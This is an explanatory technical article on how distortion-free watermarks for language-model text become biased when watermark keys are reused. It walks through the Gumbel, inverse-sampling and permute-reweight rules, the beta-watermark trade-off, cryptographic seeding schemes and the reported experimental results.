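# Bias in distortion-free text watermarks when keys are reused (Wu et al., 2024)

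## What is a distortion-free watermark, and what does it promise?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a language model produces. Readers cannot see it, but someone with a secret key can test a passage for it and judge whether the passage came from that model. A distortion-free watermark guarantees that, averaged over all the keys the provider might have drawn, every text is exactly as likely as it would have been with no watermark. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, studied what happens to that guarantee when a provider uses the same key to choose more than one word.

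### Sampling with a key

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The provider's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

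In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed changing only how the server picks each token, not the model itself. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he described picking the token with a cryptographic pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The function takes the provider's secret key and some context, such as the preceding few tokens, and outputs a watermark key for that token. The watermark key seeds whatever numbers the server needs to make the choice. Wu and colleagues describe the choice as an adjustment rule, F, which takes the model's next-token distribution P and a watermark key k and returns the distribution F(P, k) from which the server samples.

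Some watermarks change the probabilities of the model's output, even when averaged over keys. The soft watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses the key to mark part of the vocabulary as green, then adds a fixed amount, delta, to the score of every green token before sampling. Green tokens then appear more often than they otherwise would, and a detector can count them. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the key makes one of the two green, with equal chances for each. With delta at 2, the likelier token's probability rises to about 0.985 when it is green and falls to about 0.549 when the other token is green. The average over keys is about 0.77, so the watermarked model picks the less likely token more than twice as often as the original model does. *BiMark* (2025), a later watermarking paper, gives this kind of bias as the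 reason for schemes that preserve the original distribution.

For a distortion-free rule F, the average of F(P, k)(t) over the keys k equals P(t) for every distribution P and every token t.

A fair coin toss shows how a watermark can be distortion-free and still leave a trace. The key supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the server outputs heads if the number is at most one half and tails otherwise. The key determines the result, but half of the keys give heads and half give tails, so someone who sees one toss without knowing the key sees an ordinary fair coin.

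### Detection as a hypothesis test

The watermark is detectable as a match between the text and the key. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) gives a score that works for this coin. If the key supplies the number u, heads scores ln(1/u) and tails scores ln(1/(1 − u)). Suppose u is 0.2. The watermarking server outputs heads, which scores 1.61. A person who didn't know the key and happened to write tails there would score 0.22.

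Text generated independently of the key scores 1 per toss on average, whatever it contains. Text from the watermarking server scores an average of 1 plus an amount proportional to the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's choice. For a fair coin, this amount is ln 2, about 0.69. Over 100 tosses, the total should be near 100 for unmarked text, with a standard deviation of 10, and near 169 for marked text.

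The detector starts from the null hypothesis that the text has no watermark, adds up the token scores, and rejects the hypothesis if the total passes a threshold that unwatermarked text rarely reaches. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that pass the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that do. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford (2023) measure more directly how likely a score is to arise by chance. Their detector scores the text against the real key, then against many random keys, and reports how often a random key fits at least as well. Neither procedure needs the model or the prompt, which is useful because people who publish a model's text often leave the prompt out.

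Predictable text carries little watermark signal, because the key can't affect the choice of the next token when the model is already certain of it. On two small open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect their strongest watermark from 35 tokens, at a p-value of 0.01 or less, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, gives more predictable answers, and they could detect the watermark at the same significance level in only about a quarter of its responses, with a median length of around 100 tokens.

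### The three adjustment rules

Wu and colleagues identify three distortion-free rules in the literature: inverse sampling, the Gumbel rule and permute-reweight. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5 to token A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C can illustrate how each works.

The inverse-sampling rule extends the coin example to any number of tokens. The server lays the probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1, so that A occupies 0 to 0.5, B occupies 0.5 to 0.8, and C occupies the rest. The watermark key supplies one number, and the server outputs the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.62, the server outputs B. Since the number is uniform over keys, it falls in B's stretch with probability 0.3, the width of that stretch. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the argument holds for any ordering of the tokens. Their version shuffles the order with the key, so that a detector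 can compare a token's place in the shuffled order with the key's number without using the model's probabilities.

Under the Gumbel rule, the key supplies a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The server adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and outputs the token with the largest sum. The logarithms for A, B and C are about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the key supplies 0.10, 0.40 and 1.50, the sums are −0.59, −0.80 and −0.11, so the server outputs C even though it is the least likely token.

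Picking the token with the largest sum preserves the model's probabilities. A Gumbel number is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so this rule is equivalent to giving each token an alarm that goes off at a random moment, at a rate equal to the token's probability, and picking the token whose alarm goes off first. The chance that a given alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the total of all the rates. The rates add up to 1, so each token is picked with exactly the model's probability. The detector looks for text whose tokens had unusually large Gumbel numbers. This sampling rule is the basis of Aaronson's proposal, which he later called the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

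In permute-reweight, which Zhengmian Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, the key supplies a random order of the tokens, and the server lays their probabilities along a line from 0 to 1 in that order. It then removes the probability in the first half of the line, doubles the probability in the second half, and samples from the result with true randomness. If the order is B, A, C, then B fills the line up to 0.3, A runs from 0.3 to 0.8, and C takes the rest. B lies wholly in the first half, so its probability drops to 0. A keeps the 0.3 that lies beyond the midpoint, which doubles to 0.6, and C's 0.2 doubles to 0.4.

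The reverse of this order, C, A, B, is equally likely and leaves probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, which is the original distribution. The same holds for every order and its reverse, because the part of a token's probability that lies in the first half under one order lies in the second half under the other. The average over all orders is therefore also the original distribution.

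Given the distribution and the watermark key, inverse sampling and the Gumbel rule allow only one token, but with permute-reweight the server still has to sample, between A and C in the example.

### Where the watermark keys come from

The averages above assume a random key for each token. But a provider holds one secret key and derives the watermark keys from it so that a detector can recompute them from the text alone.

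Aaronson's scheme and that of Hu and colleagues hash the secret key together with the preceding tokens. Longer stretches of tokens repeat less often, which makes the watermark harder to notice, but changing one word spoils the score of every stretch that contains it. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the length in use was five tokens. If an editor might change one word in every K, he advised using the longest stretch shorter than K.

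Phrases can recur within a single answer, and the hash returns the same watermark key each time the context repeats. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed, using prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies, that hashing can visibly distort the output by making certain tokens repeat far too often. To prevent this, the server keeps a history list of every context it has used in the current generation. When a context comes up again, the server samples the next token without a watermark, so no watermark key is used twice in the same answer. This step is called repeated-context masking.

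The history list also explains why the papers seem to disagree about whether Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Wu and colleagues include the list in their description and class the scheme as distortion-free for a single generation, while Kuditipudi and colleagues describe only the hashing and say the scheme is not distortion-free.

A provider can also hash the secret key with the token's position, so that the tenth token of every answer has the same watermark key. Because no position occurs twice in one answer, the provider doesn't need a history list. Wu and colleagues attribute this method to Christ and colleagues, but this is only partly accurate, because Christ and colleagues use position alone only in a preliminary scheme for a model that gives a single response. Their final scheme draws the opening tokens with true randomness until they contain enough entropy, then seeds the rest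 with both that opening and the position. Two answers will almost never share a high-entropy opening, so the seeds almost never repeat. The drawback, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, is that changing any token in the text that serves as the seed breaks the watermark in what follows.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a fixed list of random keys. For each answer, the server picks a random starting point on the list and moves along it one entry per token. The detector is not given the starting point, so it searches the whole list for the stretch that best fits the text. This makes the watermark robust to insertions and deletions, but detection time grows with the length of the list. A list of n entries also allows at most n different answers to the same prompt. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) names limited diversity and detection that takes a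 lot of computation as the weaknesses of a recent distortion-free scheme that withstands edits.

### Three levels of the guarantee

Wu and colleagues use "key collision" to mean that the same watermark key seeds the adjustment rule more than once. They distinguish three guarantees that "distortion-free" can refer to.

A watermark is step-wise distortion-free if its adjustment rule satisfies the averaging equation, so that any single token keeps its distribution. It is weakly distortion-free if one whole generation keeps its distribution. Let P(x) be the model's probability of a text x, and let W(x | k) be the watermarked model's probability of x under a sequence of keys k. A weakly distortion-free watermark requires the average of W(x | k) over k to equal P(x). A strongly distortion-free watermark preserves the joint distribution of any number of generations. For texts x₁ to x_N, the average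 of the product W(x₁ | k₁) × … × W(x_N | k_N) over the keys must equal P(x₁) × … × P(x_N).

If every token has its own independent key, a rule that is distortion-free for single tokens is also distortion-free for the whole text. This is because the average of the product of the token probabilities equals the product of their averages, and each of those averages is the model's own probability. A scheme with a distortion-free rule and no key collisions within an answer is therefore weakly distortion-free. According to Wu and colleagues, all three ways of choosing keys meet this standard. If there were also no collisions across answers, the scheme would be strongly distortion-free.

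Hu and colleagues had already defined a guarantee that covers several answers, called n-shot undetectability. According to *BiMark*, they proposed to meet it by marking only tokens whose context is new. For this to work across answers, the server has to keep its list of past contexts from one answer to the next.

The other schemes' guarantees also have conditions. Christ and colleagues understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold only while no two outputs share a stretch of a certain length. They promise that no efficient test can distinguish their own final scheme's watermarked model from the original, even over many queries, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than exact equality. Kuditipudi and colleagues promise exact equality for a single query. Across multiple queries, they promise that the answers will be jointly indistinguishable from ordinary output only if no element of the key list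 is used twice.

They also calculate how long that can last. Two answers of m tokens, each starting at a random point on a list of n keys, overlap with a probability of roughly 2m/n. T answers form about T²/2 pairs, so the chance of any overlap is at most about mT²/n, and the list must be much longer than mT² to keep it small. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each would need far more than 100 million keys, and the detector has to search all of them. With shorter lists the answers will correlate, though Kuditipudi and colleagues report that the effect was unnoticeable in practice.

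Wu and colleagues claim that collisions are inevitable under these ways of choosing keys and that once keys collide, no watermark that carries a signal can be strongly distortion-free. They propose the beta-watermark, a gentler version of permute-reweight, which is meant to reduce the resulting bias but is somewhat harder to detect.

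## Why does reusing a key bias the output?

Suppose a server tosses a fair coin for each of two users who send the same prompt. Two independent tosses match half the time. If the server applies the Gumbel rule with the same watermark key both times, the tosses always match, because the key fixes the result. Averaged over keys, each user still gets heads half the time. But the pair of results is biased, since both users get heads with probability one half instead of one quarter, and the same holds for tails.

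Wu and colleagues give the example of a person who dislikes an answer and asks the model to try again. If the watermark keys come from the preceding tokens, the server picks the same first token as before. The second token then has the same context and therefore the same key, and so on, so the new answer can be a copy of the old one. Inverse sampling has the same problem. The effect is weaker when the prompts differ and only a phrase recurs, because the model's probabilities after the phrase differ too. But the same tokens still have large Gumbel numbers after that phrase in every answer, so the server is more likely to pick them each time.

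### Why an exact guarantee leaves no signal

Wu and colleagues prove that no adjustment rule can avoid this bias and still add a watermark. Their Theorem 4.10 uses the simplest case, in which the server generates a single token from the same prompt several times with the same watermark key. Two of these tokens are enough to show the argument.

Let X be F(P, k)(t), the probability of token t under key k. For a distortion-free rule, the average of X over keys is P(t). Once the key is fixed, the two draws are independent, so both give t with probability X². For the watermark to be strongly distortion-free, the average of X² must equal P(t)², which is the square of the average of X. By Jensen's inequality, the average of X² is at least the square of the average of X, and the two are equal only if X is the same for every key. So F(P, k)(t) must equal P(t) for every key. The same holds for every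 token, so no key changes the distribution, and a detector cannot find the watermark by comparing the text with the key.

Reusing a key still biases the output when the key only shifts the probabilities, rather than determining the token as in Gumbel. Suppose half of the keys give a fair coin an 80% chance of heads and the other half give it a 20% chance. Two draws under the same key are then both heads with probability 0.64 or 0.04, depending on the key. The average is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for two independent fair flips. The excess of 0.09 is the variance across keys of X, the probability of heads under a given key.

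### How far one key shifts the distribution

To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues compare the model's distribution with the distribution under one fixed key. For each token they take the smaller of its two probabilities, and the sum of these is the overlap. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance, and its average over keys is the expected total variation:

D(P, F) = 1 − E_k[ Σ_t min{P(t), F(P, k)(t)} ].

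The total variation is 0 if every key leaves the distribution unchanged. It also measures the strength of the watermark, because no detector looking at a single token can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than this amount, even with both the key and the model's probabilities. A provider that wants less bias under a repeated key therefore has to accept a weaker watermark.

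Theorem 4.9 gives the expected total variation for each rule. Under the Gumbel and inverse-sampling rules, a key puts all the probability on one token. For a share P(t) of the keys, that token is t, and the overlap with the model's original distribution is P(t). The average overlap is therefore ΣP(t)², and the expected total variation is 1 − ΣP(t)². This is also the chance that two independent draws from the unwatermarked model would differ. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected total variation is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

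Permute-reweight has six equally likely orders for these three tokens:

| Order of tokens | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.433 |

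The averages in the bottom row match the model's probabilities, but the probabilities for each individual order differ noticeably from them. Two draws under the same key agree 68% of the time, compared with 38% for independent draws and 100% under the Gumbel rule.

For permute-reweight, Wu and colleagues give bounds on the expected total variation instead of a formula. If m is the largest token probability, the expected value lies between 0.5(1 − m) and 0.5 − max(m − 0.5, 0), or between 0.25 and 0.5 here. The proof pairs each token order with its reverse. If the midpoint of the line cuts a token's probability into pieces a and b, the overlaps under the two orders add up to 1 + 2·min(a, b). The smaller piece can't exceed half of m, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows because a token with probability above 0.5 always straddles the midpoint, with at least m − 0.5 on each side.

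Permute-reweight is never worse than the other two rules on this measure, but its advantage depends on the distribution. With 100 equally likely tokens, its expected total variation is 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the Gumbel rule. With two equally likely tokens, both rules have an expected total variation of 0.5, because permute-reweight removes half of the probability and leaves only one token.

### How small differences accumulate

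Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove a related impossibility result with a different argument. They consider a user who sends the same prompt repeatedly while the provider's key stays fixed. If a watermark is detectable, the distribution of answers differs from the model's for at least some keys. Repeating the prompt magnifies this difference, however small it is.

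Wu et al. measure similarity with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, found by multiplying the two probabilities of each outcome, taking the square root, and adding up the results. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and below 1 for any others. For a fair coin and one that the key has tilted to 80/20, it is √0.40 + √0.10, or about 0.949. Coefficients multiply over independent draws, so after 50 draws it is about 0.07. The total variation distance is at least one minus the coefficient, so by then it is at least about 0.93. A user would notice the tilt without any key, because the tilted coin gives about 40 heads in 50 tosses, while a fair coin gives about 25. With a tilt of only 55/45, the coefficient would take about 2,100 draws to fall to 0.07.

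This argument fixes one key for the comparison, whereas Theorem 4.10 averages over keys. It also assumes the observer has unlimited computing power, which matters for the cryptographic schemes below.

### Are key collisions inevitable?

Wu and colleagues argue that key reuse is unavoidable because each way of choosing keys offers a finite number of them. A fixed list has one key per entry, and hashing the position gives at most one key per position. They estimate that the longest texts models can produce have 10,000 to a million positions. When keys are chosen by position, reuse begins with the second answer because every answer starts at position one.

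The count is much less informative for hashed contexts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token contexts. A provider generating a trillion tokens a day would need some 90 million years to use each once. Contexts repeat much sooner because people send the same prompts and models repeat stock phrases. At the start of an answer, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the context is however many tokens the answer has so far, so the first token of every answer has an empty context and the same watermark key.

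Wu and colleagues use their Theorem 4.1 to argue that a provider can't avoid collisions by rotating among many secret keys instead, because the number of keys must be finite. A detector that doesn't know which of M keys the server used has to try them all and take the highest score. If unwatermarked text passes the threshold for one key with probability p, it passes for at least one of M independent keys with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. For p = 1% and M = 100, this is 63%, and it approaches 100% as M grows.

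The theorem is correct for a fixed detection threshold, but a provider can raise the threshold. Wu and colleagues show that, with their detector, an unwatermarked text of n tokens exceeds its expected score by t√n with a probability of at most exp(−2t²). Under this bound, a 1% false positive rate for one key requires t = 1.52. Keeping the overall rate at 1% with 100 keys requires a rate of about 0.01% per key, or t = 2.15. Even a million keys would require only t = 3.03.

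Using more keys requires longer texts and more computation for detection. A watermarked text's surplus score grows in proportion to its length n, while the threshold grows in proportion to t√n, so the length needed for detection grows with t². Compared with a single key, that length doubles for 100 keys and quadruples for a million. The detector also has to score the text once for every key.

A large pool of keys makes collisions rarer but does not eliminate them. If the server picks at random from a million secret keys, two of the first 1,200 answers will more likely than not share one. With hashed contexts, this matters only if those two answers also share a context. Theorem 4.1 therefore does not rule out large pools, but it shows that they require substantial resources.

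### Taking the seed from the answer

Christ and colleagues addressed the problem of multiple answers a year before Wu and colleagues published. They considered giving each answer an identifier, r, so that the server could seed token j with the secret key, r and j together. If r were a counter, the provider would have to keep count and the detector would have to try every value. If r were a random string, the detector would need some way to learn it, and the server can't simply print it in the text.

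Their final scheme therefore uses the answer's own unmarked opening as r. The server adds up −log₂ of the probability of each token it picks, a total they call empirical entropy, and ends the opening once the total reaches a set number of bits, λ. Any opening that reaches λ bits had a probability of at most 2^−λ, so the chance that a new answer repeats one of t − 1 earlier openings is at most (t − 1) × 2^−λ. With λ at 100, the chance of any repeat among a trillion answers is below one in two million, even if a user sends the same prompt every time. If an answer is so predictable that the total never reaches λ, the server leaves it unmarked.

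Wu and colleagues treat the scheme as position hashing and mark it as not strongly distortion-free. But the full version repeats keys so rarely that it almost never meets the premise of Theorem 4.10.

The guarantee is still computational, not exact. It holds against any test that runs in polynomial time, even if the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. Christ and colleagues base this on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

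They also prove that exact equality is impossible against an observer with unlimited computing power, who could collect a moderate number of answers from each model and run the detector on them with every possible secret key. One key would flag many of the watermarked answers and few of the others. For a 128-bit key, this means trying about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. The scheme is therefore compatible with the 2025 theorem of Wu, Cui and colleagues, since the distributions differ for a fixed key but nobody without the key can feasibly find the difference.

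In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues write that a way of choosing keys with an infinite key volume could avoid collisions and might still give a strongly distortion-free watermark. Seeding from the text comes close, because the number of possible openings grows with the length of the text. However, a finite secret key still rules out exact equality.

The scheme is also fragile, because the detector needs the opening of the text intact. Christ and colleagues give a second version that renews the seed throughout the text. This lets the detector work from an excerpt, but the detector still needs a long unbroken stretch. A user can defeat the watermark by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis.

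Detection is also guaranteed only for long texts. The proof covers answers whose empirical entropy is at least about 5.8λ√L bits, where L is the length in bits. With λ at 100, even perfectly random text would need to be about 333,000 bits long, or nearly 20,000 tokens at GPT-4's 17 bits per token. A provider could use a lower detection threshold than the proof does, but this would produce more false positives.

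### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, aim to keep the computational guarantee while tolerating edits, and they quantify the trade-off in choosing the length of a hashed context. If the context is ℓ bits long, contexts start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, and the watermark remains detectable only if errors affect well under one bit in ℓ. A watermark that withstands a fixed percentage of errors in text of any length therefore needs a small ℓ, and then a few answers are enough to reveal correlations.

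An alternative is a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key. For each answer, the server generates a fresh codeword and samples with its bits instead of random numbers. Suppose the tokens are bits and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.3. The server raises this probability to 0.6 if the codeword's bit is 1 and lowers it to 0 if the codeword's bit is 0. Since the codeword's bit looks like a fair coin toss, the average probability is still 0.3.

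These are the same probabilities that permute-reweight gives for a two-token vocabulary. Using a fresh codeword for each answer prevents the bias of Theorem 4.9, which would return in full if the server reused one codeword for every answer.

The detector can work without identifying which codeword the server used, because all codewords share a hidden structure. The decoding key is a list of parity checks, each a small set of positions whose bits should add up to an even number. Unwatermarked text passes about half of the checks, while watermarked text passes noticeably more, even after someone has edited it, because it is a noisy copy of a codeword. Detection time does not depend on how many different answers the server can produce, so the provider avoids the slower detection that comes with a large pool of secret keys.

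Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark withstands any fixed rate of random substitutions below one half. It can also withstand random deletions if the text has enough entropy and doesn't repeat words too often. But their proofs need stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. They assume either that Learning Parity with Noise takes more than about 2^√n steps to solve, or that both it and a less studied problem, planted XOR, are hard for polynomial-time algorithms. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in their first version, so they changed the parameters. The error didn't affect their proof from Learning Parity with Noise alone.

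*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) notes that these codes are formally necessary for any watermark that is both undetectable and robust. Wang and Shang instead build their schemes from probabilistic automata and pursue the two aims separately. The number of different answers their practical scheme allows grows exponentially, while a separate theoretical construction has a cryptographic guarantee of undetectability.

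The robustness proofs concern changes to bits, but people edit words. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass point out that random changes to tokens do not become random changes to bits under a simple binary encoding. They also note that earlier robust schemes require many tokens to have entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless the provider can predict the output distribution well enough to choose a better encoding. Their own construction works on whole tokens and requires only that a fixed share of them have one bit of entropy each. Its protection against random word substitutions relies on the same assumption about Learning Parity with Noise, and its protection against deletions requires further assumptions.

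## How large is the bias, and how far does the beta-watermark reduce it?

A provider that reuses keys can reduce the bias by letting each key change the probabilities less. Permute-reweight uses the key to order the tokens, then removes the first half of the probability and doubles the second half. The beta-watermark of Wu and colleagues instead gives the first half a total probability of β and the second half 1 − β. β can range from 0, which is ordinary permute-reweight, to 0.5, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged and so adds no watermark.

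If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key orders them B, A, C, a server using a β of 0.2 multiplies the first half of the total probability in that order by 0.4 and the second half by 1.6. B drops from 0.3 to 0.12, whereas permute-reweight would have removed it. A, which spans the midpoint, rises to 0.56, and C rises to 0.32.

### A mixture of marked and unmarked sampling

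Definition 5.1 in the paper builds the beta rule from two runs of permute-reweight. It takes 1 − β times the result under the key's order, F, and adds β times the result under the reverse order. The two results always average to the model's own distribution, P, so the reverse order gives 2P − F. The beta rule is therefore

(1 − β)F + β(2P − F) = (1 − 2β)F + 2βP.

This identity follows directly from Wu and colleagues' definition, though they do not state it. A server could therefore get the same output by sampling each token from the unmarked model with probability 2β and using permute-reweight otherwise. When β is 0.2, the server in effect marks a random 60% of the tokens.

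The expected total variation shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − 2β because the unmarked part of the mixture contributes no bias. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.433 to 0.26 at β = 0.2. The paper's Theorem 5.4 gives a looser upper bound of 0.333 for this case.

The correlation between two answers falls faster. Under permute-reweight, two draws with the same key agree 30 percentage points more often than the 38% expected from independent draws. The beta-watermark multiplies this excess by (1 − 2β)², so at β = 0.2 the draws agree about 49% of the time.

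### Scoring a token's place in the order

The detector that Hu and colleagues published for permute-reweight needs the model's probabilities, and therefore the prompt. Wu and colleagues replaced it with one that needs only the text and the secret key. For each token, the detector recomputes the watermark key from the preceding tokens, rebuilds the random order of the vocabulary and looks up the token's place in it. The watermark favors tokens late in the order, so a later place earns a higher score:

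s = 1 / (1 + exp(−C(r − 0.5))),

where r is the token's place divided by the size of the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues set C to 10 in their experiments. A token nine-tenths of the way along then scores 0.98, and a token one-tenth of the way along scores 0.02. Unmarked text averages 0.5 per token.

Raising β reduces the bias but also weakens the watermark's signal. The average surplus per token shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2β, while the random variation in the total still grows with the square root of the text's length. The length needed for detection therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2β)². Compared with β = 0, detection takes about 2.8 times as much text at β = 0.2 and 6.25 times as much at β = 0.3. Halving the excess agreement between repeated draws roughly doubles the text needed to detect the watermark.

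### A hundred responses to each prompt

To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. BART-large (400 million parameters) summarized news articles, and mBART, a multilingual version, translated English into Romanian. The server made each watermark key from the preceding five tokens and cleared its history list before each batch.

Wu et al. scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For each prompt, they compared the average score of the 100 watermarked responses with the average for the unmarked model. ΔBLEU is the average absolute difference over all prompts. Comparing two runs of the unmarked model gives a ΔBLEU of 0.77, because averages of 100 random responses differ by chance.

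The table shows these translation results alongside detection rates from a separate experiment, in which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model generated text from web-page prompts.

| Watermark | ΔBLEU, translation | True positive rate, LLaMA-2 text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | – |
| Gumbel rule | 5.64 | not reported |
| Inverse sampling | 5.54 | not reported |
| Beta, β = 0 (permute-reweight) | 1.24 | 94.7% |
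| Beta, β = 0.05 | 1.18 | 92.7% |
| Beta, β = 0.1 | 1.03 | 89.1% |
| Beta, β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 71.1% |
| Beta, β = 0.3 | 0.86 | 40.7% |
| Soft, δ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 24.4% |
| Soft, δ = 1 | 1.47 | 76.8% |
| Soft, δ = 1.5 | 2.53 | 94.6% |
| Soft, δ = 2 | 3.78 | 99.1% |

*True positive rates are at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.*

ΔBLEU counts a gap in either direction, so it reflects lost variety as well as any general shift in quality. Under the Gumbel and inverse-sampling rules, the key fixes each token, so the 100 responses to a prompt are nearly identical and may be better or worse than the model's average. The high values for these rules therefore don't mean that the watermarks make translations worse on average.

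A rough calculation supports this reading. The average of 100 independent responses varies a tenth as much as a single response. If all 100 watermarked responses were identical, their gap from an unmarked run should be about 7.1 times the gap between two unmarked runs. The measured ratios are 7.3 for the Gumbel rule and 7.2 for inverse sampling. By the same calculation, the average of 100 responses varies about as much as the average of 24 independent responses under permute-reweight, and about as much as the average of 66 at β = 0.3.

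The results also fit the mixture identity, which predicts that the key's contribution to the gap is proportional to 1 − 2β. If chance and the key contribute independently, their squares add, and removing the chance part leaves 0.97 at β = 0 and 0.39 at β = 0.3. The second figure is 40% of the first, as predicted. The ratios for the settings in between are within 0.1 of their predicted values.

The way the server chooses keys can matter more than the watermarking rule. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues repeated the summarization test with all three ways of choosing keys and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable. The perplexity gap between two unmarked runs was 0.30. With hashed contexts, the gap was 1.89 for the Gumbel rule and 1.94 for inverse sampling, and hashing the position gave similar values. With a fixed key list, the gaps were only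 0.37 and 0.33, because the list is read from a random starting point and a repeated prompt seldom gets the same keys in the same places.

### What the smaller bias costs

Setting β to 0.3 removes most of the measurable bias, but also most of the detector's power. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector finds 40.7% of the watermarked texts, compared with 94.7% for permute-reweight. At a rate of 0.1%, it finds 25.4%, compared with 90.3%. Smaller values of β weaken detection less, and at β = 0.1 the detector still finds 89.1% of texts at the 1% rate.

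These detection rates are probably conservative. The thresholds match a bound that guarantees the stated false positive rate but is far from tight. For scores with C at 10, the 1% threshold lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the actual false positive rate is closer to 0.005%. A provider could detect more watermarked text by testing unmarked text and setting a lower threshold based on the results.

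With δ at 1.5, the soft watermark is as easy to detect as permute-reweight, at 94.6%, but its ΔBLEU is 2.53, about twice as high. This comparison is indirect because the bias figures come from translation and the detection figures come from open-ended text by a different model. The trade-off between bias and detectability might differ if both were measured on the same model and task. The main detection table also omits the Gumbel and inverse-sampling rules, so it doesn't show how much detectability a provider would lose by choosing permute-reweight over them.

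Longer texts can make up for a weaker signal. In *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary permute-reweight on three newer models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 52% of 250-token texts and 81% of 500-token texts. A β of about 0.15 doubles the length needed, so a 500-token text with that setting should be about as hard to detect as a 250-token text without the softening.

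By contrast, the ensemble method in that paper strengthens the watermark by applying permute-reweight several times to each token, with a different secret key each time. Using five keys raised detection at 250 tokens from 52% to 74%. But each application removes half of the remaining probability, so five leave about 1/32 of the original. This should make repeated answers much more alike, though the paper tested quality only on single responses.

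Editing also weakens the beta-watermark more than Wu and colleagues suggest. They describe it as robust to random changes in up to 30% of tokens. They measure detection by the chance that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. Changing 30% of tokens lowers this chance from 0.99 to 0.74 at β = 0 and from 0.94 to 0.62 at β = 0.3. Most of this loss comes from the five-token context, because a token keeps its signal only if it and the five tokens before it are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

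### An anomaly in single responses

All of these distortion-free watermarks should leave the average quality of single responses unchanged. Wu and colleagues report no significant bias for summarization and text generation, and a figure caption extends the claim to translation. Their translation scores fit this claim less well. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation's meaning with a human version, the model scored 0.268 without a watermark. It scored 0.289 with inverse sampling and 0.307 with the Gumbel rule, but stayed almost the same with permute-reweight, at 0.267.

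The differences look too large to be sampling noise. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 1,999 test sentences, the difference is about 6 standard errors for the Gumbel rule and 3.5 for inverse sampling. Both rules also raised BLEU from 10.9 to between 11.7 and 11.9.

Key reuse across prompts could be the cause, although this is conjecture. The first tokens of all the translations share one watermark key, so one draw of random numbers may have favored good openings in all of them. Averaging over many sentences under one secret key does not cancel this chance advantage.

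The summarization results give this idea some support. With hashed contexts, inverse sampling and the Gumbel rule both kept the average perplexity within 0.1 of the unmarked model's 6.42. With a fixed key list, where every summary draws on the same small stock of keys, inverse sampling lowered it to 6.18 and the Gumbel rule raised it to 6.64. Lucky and unlucky keys would produce shifts in opposite directions, but an error in the code could also explain them. Repeating the test with many secret keys would help show which explanation is right.

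### UWBench

In September 2025 the same group released UWBench, a benchmark for distortion-free watermarks, along with the impossibility proof for repeated prompts. Wu, Cui and colleagues used the same kind of gap but generated 1,000 responses to each of only 10 prompts. They translated from Romanian into English and made keys from the two preceding tokens instead of five.

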